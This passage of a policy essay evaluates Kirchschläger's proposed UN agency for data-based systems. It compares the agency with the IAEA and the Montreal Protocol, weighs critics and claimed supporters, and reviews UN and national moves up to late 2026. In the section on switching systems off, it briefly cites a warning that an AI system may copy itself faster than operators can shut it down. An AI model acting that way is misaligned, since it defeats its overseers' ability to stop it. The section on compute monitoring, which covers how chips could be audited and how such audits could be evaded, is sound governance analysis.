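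The IAEA did not stop the arms race either. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, almost thirty years after the agency opened. Kirchschläger gives international rules and the IAEA most of the credit for preventing anything worse, but deterrence and luck may deserve some of it. The agency's founding still offers his proposal some support. It came during a tense phase of the Cold War, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, so states don't have to trust each other to set up such a body.

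Both cases also had practical advantages. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest could earn money from substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries switch, so states had reasons to join that didn't depend on goodwill.

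Data-based systems have no general substitute, and the same system is often both useful and harmful. A program that finds security flaws in software helps the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Some uses do have substitutes, though. An employer barred from using a discriminatory hiring program can go back to reading applications. The ozone precedent therefore fits a treaty against a few named practices, such as social scoring, better than it fits an agency that oversees all data-based systems.

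States also need to agree on the danger. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that China, Russia and the United States would all tend to regard nuclear proliferation as harmful, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already agree that the most capable models could threaten national security, and that testing will produce better evidence. That agreement may be enough for an agency concerned with national security. The IDA would also need states to agree on surveillance, democracy and dictatorship, and test results won't settle those disagreements because they are about values.

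Principle 18 bans autonomous weapons, which Nabil uses as an example. When the UN voted on its first resolution on such weapons in late 2023, five states, including Russia and India, voted against it, and eight, including China, Israel and Turkey, abstained. The resolution wasn't binding and mainly stressed the need to understand and address the problem.

### 4. Data-based systems are easy to switch off

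Kirchschläger argues that data-based systems are easier to control than nuclear technology or CFCs for three reasons. The systems need electricity, so someone can cut the power. They need a flow of data, so someone can disconnect them. They also leave data traces, so investigators can identify who is responsible.

This description fits a chatbot that a company runs in its own data centre, but not a model that people can download. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model offline. If a small group used one to write thousands of racist messages, the only record of how they did it might be on their own computer, which they could wipe. Cutting the power would require finding that computer, and every other copy would keep running. Hatz notes that released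 weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who shares a file still has it, unlike a state that gives away uranium.

A system can also be difficult to switch off even when everyone knows where it is. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, warn that a system may be part of something people depend on, such as financial markets, or may copy itself faster than its operators can shut it down. Nordlicht's system for ranking emergency calls would raise a simpler version of the problem, because the emergency service could disconnect it safely only if the dispatchers still knew how to work without it.

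Belfield offers a better version of Kirchschläger's premise, based on how developers make the most capable models. Training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres, and only a few companies can afford it. Many steps in producing these chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

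An inspection system could require companies to report any planned training run above a set amount of computation. Auditors would then compare the data centres' usage reports with what they found on site. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is working on, which would protect trade secrets better than the unlimited access to data that Kirchschläger proposes.

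Belfield admits that this approach would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the computation needed, or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. Hatz reports that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. She also cites a study of nuclear arms control whose author thinks the difficulties are manageable if states concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

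Even if chip monitoring worked perfectly, it would cover only part of what Kirchschläger wants to regulate. It could help enforce the ban on steps towards "super-data-based systems", because these would probably need a lot of computing power. But a hiring program that rejects women or a camera system that tracks members of a minority can run on ordinary equipment. The human rights violations at the centre of the proposal are mostly of this kind, and inspectors would have to find them through complaints, tests and records.

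### 5. Precise regulation helps growth

Kirchschläger argues that precise, strictly enforced rules can be good for business, and that American regulation of air traffic allowed a whole industry to flourish. His only support is a footnote in which he credits the observation to Dorian Selz, the head of the company Squirro, who made it at a workshop at ETH Zurich on 10 April 2019.

It is plausible that regulation helped air travel grow, since people buy more plane tickets when they trust the planes, and a manufacturer can plan better when it knows the rules. But one entrepreneur's remark is not enough to show this. Air travel also grew because planes got faster and cheaper to run and because people got richer. Crediting regulation without checking these other factors is the mistake Kirchschläger illustrates with ice cream and car accidents. He also relies here on aviation, which he rejected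 as too different when he discussed the ICAO.

At most, the comparison supports precise rules. Nobody can test whether a program "serves" the Sustainable Development Goals the way aviation engineers can test whether a wing will bear a certain load. But Kirchschläger doesn't need this premise, because if human rights are a minimum that comfort and profit cannot outweigh, states should protect them even where that slows growth.

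### Narrower alternatives

Some critics reject the nuclear model altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the two technologies are too different. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also doubts the comparison, although he grants that IAEA safeguards provide confidence about nuclear material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the comparison raises false expectations and distracts from rules for particular sectors. Hatz defends the comparison on more modest grounds, arguing that people can learn even from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI, and that the bold plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold plans now.

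Nabil, who directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, makes the fullest case against a general UN agency. He argues that autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition is a human rights problem, and poor countries' lack of access to AI is a development problem, and that each needs its own institutions and expertise. A single agency for all of them, he says, would have too broad a mandate and would get caught in disputes between rival governments. He would rather have existing UN bodies take on specific tasks, such as technical standards, voluntary frameworks and advice to developing countries.

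Kirchschläger could answer that one inclusive agency prevents fragmentation, and that voluntary frameworks are more moral appeals that companies can ignore. Nabil's plan fails Kirchschläger's three questions, because no company would have to change anything. But these answers don't address Nabil's point about expertise. People who can judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians can rarely judge a hiring program, and the IDA would have to employ both kinds of expert.

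Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose something in between. States would first sign a framework convention with shared aims and then negotiate separate protocols, starting with the most urgent. The protocol on public safety would sort systems into four tiers:

- Negligible risk: no internationally coordinated restrictions.
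- Manageable risk: a licence, which national authorities could issue under common global standards.
- Tolerable risk: development and use only in an international joint laboratory, so that competing companies don't cut corners on safety.
- Unacceptable risk: no development until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

The protocol could start with a core group of states, though it should eventually apply everywhere. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate body would settle disputes.

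A student training a small model for a thesis would need no international permit under this plan. Nordlicht's system would probably also fall into the lowest tier, because it poses no global danger. Callers with strong accents would then depend entirely on their own state for protection, and Kirchschläger would object that human rights exist for people in exactly that position. He also distrusts risk ratings in general.

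States could combine the two approaches. A small international agency could monitor the largest training runs, while national authorities, following common standards, approved products that affect people's rights. Principle 15 already suggests this division of work, but states that wanted to start with the parts they could agree on would first have to drop principle 28, which bans picking and choosing.

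## Who has supported the proposal, and what the United Nations has done

Kirchschläger has campaigned since 2021 for the IDA, which governments would have to set up. He counts the UN Secretary-General, Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama and the head of OpenAI among its supporters, though most of them asked for something narrower or vaguer than the IDA. The UN has meanwhile created two bodies that study and discuss AI but cannot regulate it.

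### The campaign since 2021

Kirchschläger presented the plan at the Internet Governance Forum on 9 December 2021 with two colleagues from his institute. According to the session report, IGF's *Human Rights-Based Data-Based Systems* (2021), an online participant asked how the agency would relate to existing bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The speakers replied that it would be an umbrella organisation that coordinates and supports regional enforcement. They also wanted enforcement to work "in dialogue with private companies". The agency in the 2024 statute is much more powerful, with its own inspectors and fines.

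By July 2023 Kirchschläger had set up a campaign website for the IDA. *Artificial Intelligence creates a challenge for human rights* (2023), a post on the website of former Australian human rights commissioner Sev Ozdowski, recommends the campaign and calls for the agency by name.

In 2024 Kirchschläger published a newspaper commentary, "AI Needs UN Oversight", which Project Syndicate's *Peter G. Kirchschläger* dates to 24 April, and the draft statute appeared in academic journals. According to the University of Lucerne's *Artificial intelligence*, he also wrote a policy brief for the G20 that year with Shamira Ahmed, a researcher on data policy. They asked the G20 governments to back the IDA and to use it for development as well as supervision, for example to build technical skills in poorer countries and to check how well language models work in languages with little training data. The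 university's headline describes him as advising the G20, which overstates his role. The brief went through Think20, a network of research institutes that sends the G20 suggestions, and the G20 has not endorsed the agency.

The 2025 article came after the UN's Pact for the Future. In it, Kirchschläger calls the UN's decisions up to then "small steps". He asks the same three questions about their enforcement that he asked about earlier initiatives, and again answers no to each. His list of global dangers has grown from five to ten, and the first is now that nobody acts on the risks.

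In 2026 Kirchschläger wrote an article for a Swiss business journal asking companies to support the IDA. In November he spoke at the Humanitarian Congress in Vienna and told a Catholic news agency that he saw "global momentum" for regulation based on human rights. According to Kathpress' *Ethiker Kirchschläger*, his evidence includes protests against data centres that take local groundwater. These protesters may well want stricter rules, but they don't necessarily want a UN agency to approve software.

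In the interview *Peter G. Kirchschläger*, published on 30 November, Kromp (2026) introduces the agency as an idea that politicians now support, but her introduction doesn't name any. Kirchschläger adds the economic argument that the IDA is also necessary to stop dominant technology companies from exploiting other businesses through excessive prices. Competition authorities already have that job, so he would need to explain what a human rights agency could add. Kromp, who had read his new book, tells readers that "DS" stands for "digital systems" rather than "data-based systems", which suggests that the name he has promoted since 2021 is not yet well established.

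### What the claimed supporters asked for

In his 2026 article, Kirchschläger describes seven well-known supporters as part of one "fast growing" network behind the IDA and cites the campaign's own list of supporters. The seven supporters' statements differ a lot.

**The Elders** are a group of former leaders, founded by Nelson Mandela, that includes Mary Robinson and Ban Ki-moon. In 2024 Kirchschläger wrote that the group had taken both of his main suggestions, human rights-based systems and the IDA, from his 2021 book. The Elders did not name him or the IDA in their statement of 31 May 2023. They called for an "international AI safety agency" that draws on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for rules that keep AI consistent with human rights treaties. They also said that no existing agency has the mandate and expertise for this, which counts against Nabil's proposal to leave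 the work to existing UN bodies.

The overlap is large, and the Elders may have known the book, but the nuclear comparison was already common by then. Nine days earlier, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The similarity therefore cannot show where the Elders got the idea. In 2025 Kirchschläger wrote more carefully that the Elders "endorsed the recommendations", and no longer said that they took them from his book.

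The Elders also wanted a different procedure from Kirchschläger's. They asked states to have the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, draft a treaty, whereas he wants a UN resolution that adopts a finished statute. They did not mention market approval or companies as members, and their main examples of danger were an accidental nuclear launch and an engineered pandemic.

In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today", but that only member states could create it. Kirchschläger also cites Guterres's speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023 as a call for a body like the IDA. In that speech, Guterres welcomed some states' calls for a new UN entity and gave three possible models: the nuclear agency (IAEA), the civil aviation organisation (ICAO) and the climate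 panel (IPCC). Kirchschläger rejects ICAO and the IPCC as models. Guterres wanted the entity to administer agreed forms of monitoring, but he left open how strong it should be. *ETH Zukunftsblog*, a University of Lucerne notice about one of Kirchschläger's articles, goes further and reports that Guterres and the Elders support the IDA itself.

**Volker Türk**, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, comes closest to Kirchschläger on the principles. In his speech of 12 July 2023, he criticised regulation that relies only on risk and on companies' assessments of themselves. He preferred to build human rights into the whole life of a system, which is more or less what HRBDS means. He was much more cautious about institutions, and suggested exploring an international advisory body that could publish recommendations on particularly high-risk technologies. In the passage that Kirchschläger quotes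 in 2025, Türk says the UN can play a central role in "convening key stakeholders and advising on progress". Kirchschläger uses this passage to argue that the climate panel model is too weak, yet convening and advising are roughly what such a panel does.

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. He thought international organisations could help to apply and enforce such agreements, but he did not ask for a new organisation. Kirchschläger told the Catholic news agency Kathpress that Francis had taken up both of his demands and expressly supported them. The message gives clearer support to the first demand, binding global rules, than to the second, an International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA). According to Kathpress' *Papst beruft Ethiker Kirchschläger in Entwicklungsbehörde*, both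 demands also appear in Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. The article quotes no passage from the encyclical, so it is unclear from the article whether Leo means the IDA or international supervision more generally. Leo did choose Kirchschläger as an adviser, which shows that the Vatican takes him seriously.

Kirchschläger writes that Sam Altman called for the IDA at the World Economic Forum in 2024. Altman had explained his position more fully in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023, which proposed an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only above a high threshold of capability or computing power. Below it, companies and open-source projects could work without licences or audits. The authority would concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.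 It would therefore not cover most of the products that Kirchschläger wants the IDA to approve.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar that the world needs an equivalent of the nuclear treaty and a regulator similar to the IAEA. The regulator would set limits on research and mediate between national licensing systems, but it should avoid "overreach" and monitor "broadly objective criteria". It is doubtful whether a rule against strengthening dictatorships would rest on such criteria.

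Kirchschläger's reliance on these two is awkward, because he told Kromp that people should question technology companies' motives very critically and that the doomsday scenarios these companies spread serve their business interests. If he is right, their calls for an agency to prevent doomsday deserve the same suspicion.

The clearest endorsement by a famous person comes from the Dalai Lama. Kirchschläger reported in 2025, citing the campaign's website, that the Dalai Lama supports both human rights-based data-based systems (HRBDS) and the International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) by name. The campaign also has a network of experts, but signing a list of supporters takes little effort, and an expert who signs has not necessarily accepted all 30 principles or the draft statute.

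### What the UN decided

The UN's decisions since 2023 have matched Kirchschläger's position on human rights. In July 2023 the Human Rights Council unanimously called for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems, human oversight, accountability, and remedies for people whose rights are violated. In March 2024 the General Assembly also unanimously adopted its first general resolution on AI. It declares that people have the same rights online as offline, including throughout the life of an AI system. The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military uses.

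Guterres had meanwhile asked an advisory body of 39 experts how the UN should govern AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), they considered an international agency, the idea behind the IDA, and decided not to recommend one yet. They proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. But they also wrote that states might need a stronger institution, able to verify and enforce rules, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

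On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the Pact for the Future. In it, states promised to create the panel and the dialogue, and they agreed on the details in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they write a report that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss the panel's findings and share experience.

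The panel presented its first report at the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026), an Austrian government press release, the report covers seven subjects and mainly warns that existing safeguards cannot keep up with AI development and that access to AI is unfairly distributed around the world. Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary who attended, used the report to argue for a binding international framework with special protection for children.

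| What the IDA would do | What the new UN bodies can do |
|---|---|
| Give expert advice | The panel assesses the evidence every year |
| Bring states, companies and civil society together | The dialogue does this, but only at periodic meetings |
| Organise technical cooperation | The dialogue can discuss it but runs no programmes |
| Prepare binding rules | States can discuss rules, but neither body negotiates treaties |
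| Approve research and products | Nothing |
| Inspect companies and demand records | Nothing |
| Fine members and suspend their rights | Nothing |

The panel's report can't force a company to stop violating privacy. It may still help Kirchschläger's cause, because states that want stricter rules can now cite a UN assessment that safeguards are falling behind. But the report doesn't show that one global regulator is the best remedy.

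In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 scientists by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Since these two governments opposed even a panel that writes a report, they are unlikely to accept inspectors with access to all places and data.

States have dealt with weapons separately. JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026) reports that 130 states agreed in early September on which weapons count as autonomous, though they had not published the details. Kirchschläger's principle 18 goes further and calls for a ban, which would need such a definition.

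### Positions in late 2026

The demand for stronger international control grew quickly in the autumn. Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, reports that 22 heads of state and government called for stricter oversight of the most capable systems. JETZT describes what appears to be the same plan, from a group of states that includes Austria:

- Developers should take safety precautions that others can check, and have independent experts test new models before release.
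- Governments should agree on common requirements and tell each other about serious incidents.
- An international body could carry out inspections, set binding standards and call emergency meetings if systems pass certain limits of capability.

The third point is much closer to the IDA than anything the UN has created. It also comes from governments, and Kirchschläger's earlier list of supporters included none. But these states are worried about the most powerful models, so their inspectors would probably never examine the more ordinary systems that Kirchschläger also wants to regulate. The states also want independent tests before release, which is a weaker requirement than a permit from a world agency.

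In September, Türk called for independent checks and agreed limits. The IDA could provide both, but so could national authorities that follow a common treaty.

In Switzerland the debate is about the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that members of parliament from all parliamentary groups want the government to put global risks at the centre of the summit. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues submitted a motion that would oblige the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on serious risks from especially capable AI. On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government shares part of the aim but opposes the motion. Parliament can still adopt a motion against the government's advice. Gerhard Andrey, another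 member of parliament, warns in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. Such a treaty could one day create an agency, but the treaty would cover severe risks rather than human rights in all data-based systems.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Kirchschläger would agree with all of these, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the plan is for governments to agree on principles, and he has already seen many such agreements. He would have to count the compact among the "sermons" unless it settles who carries out the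 checks and what happens to a company that fails one.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules for fewer companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside tests and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block a dangerous training run. This power resembles the IDA's right to forbid research, and evaluators who are there every day might notice more than visiting inspectors. But a national government would hold the power, and it would act on danger rather than on violations of human rights. Amodei's plan could start as soon as one country passed the law, without waiting for the General Assembly. People in other countries would depend on that government's judgement for their protection and have no say in how it used its power.
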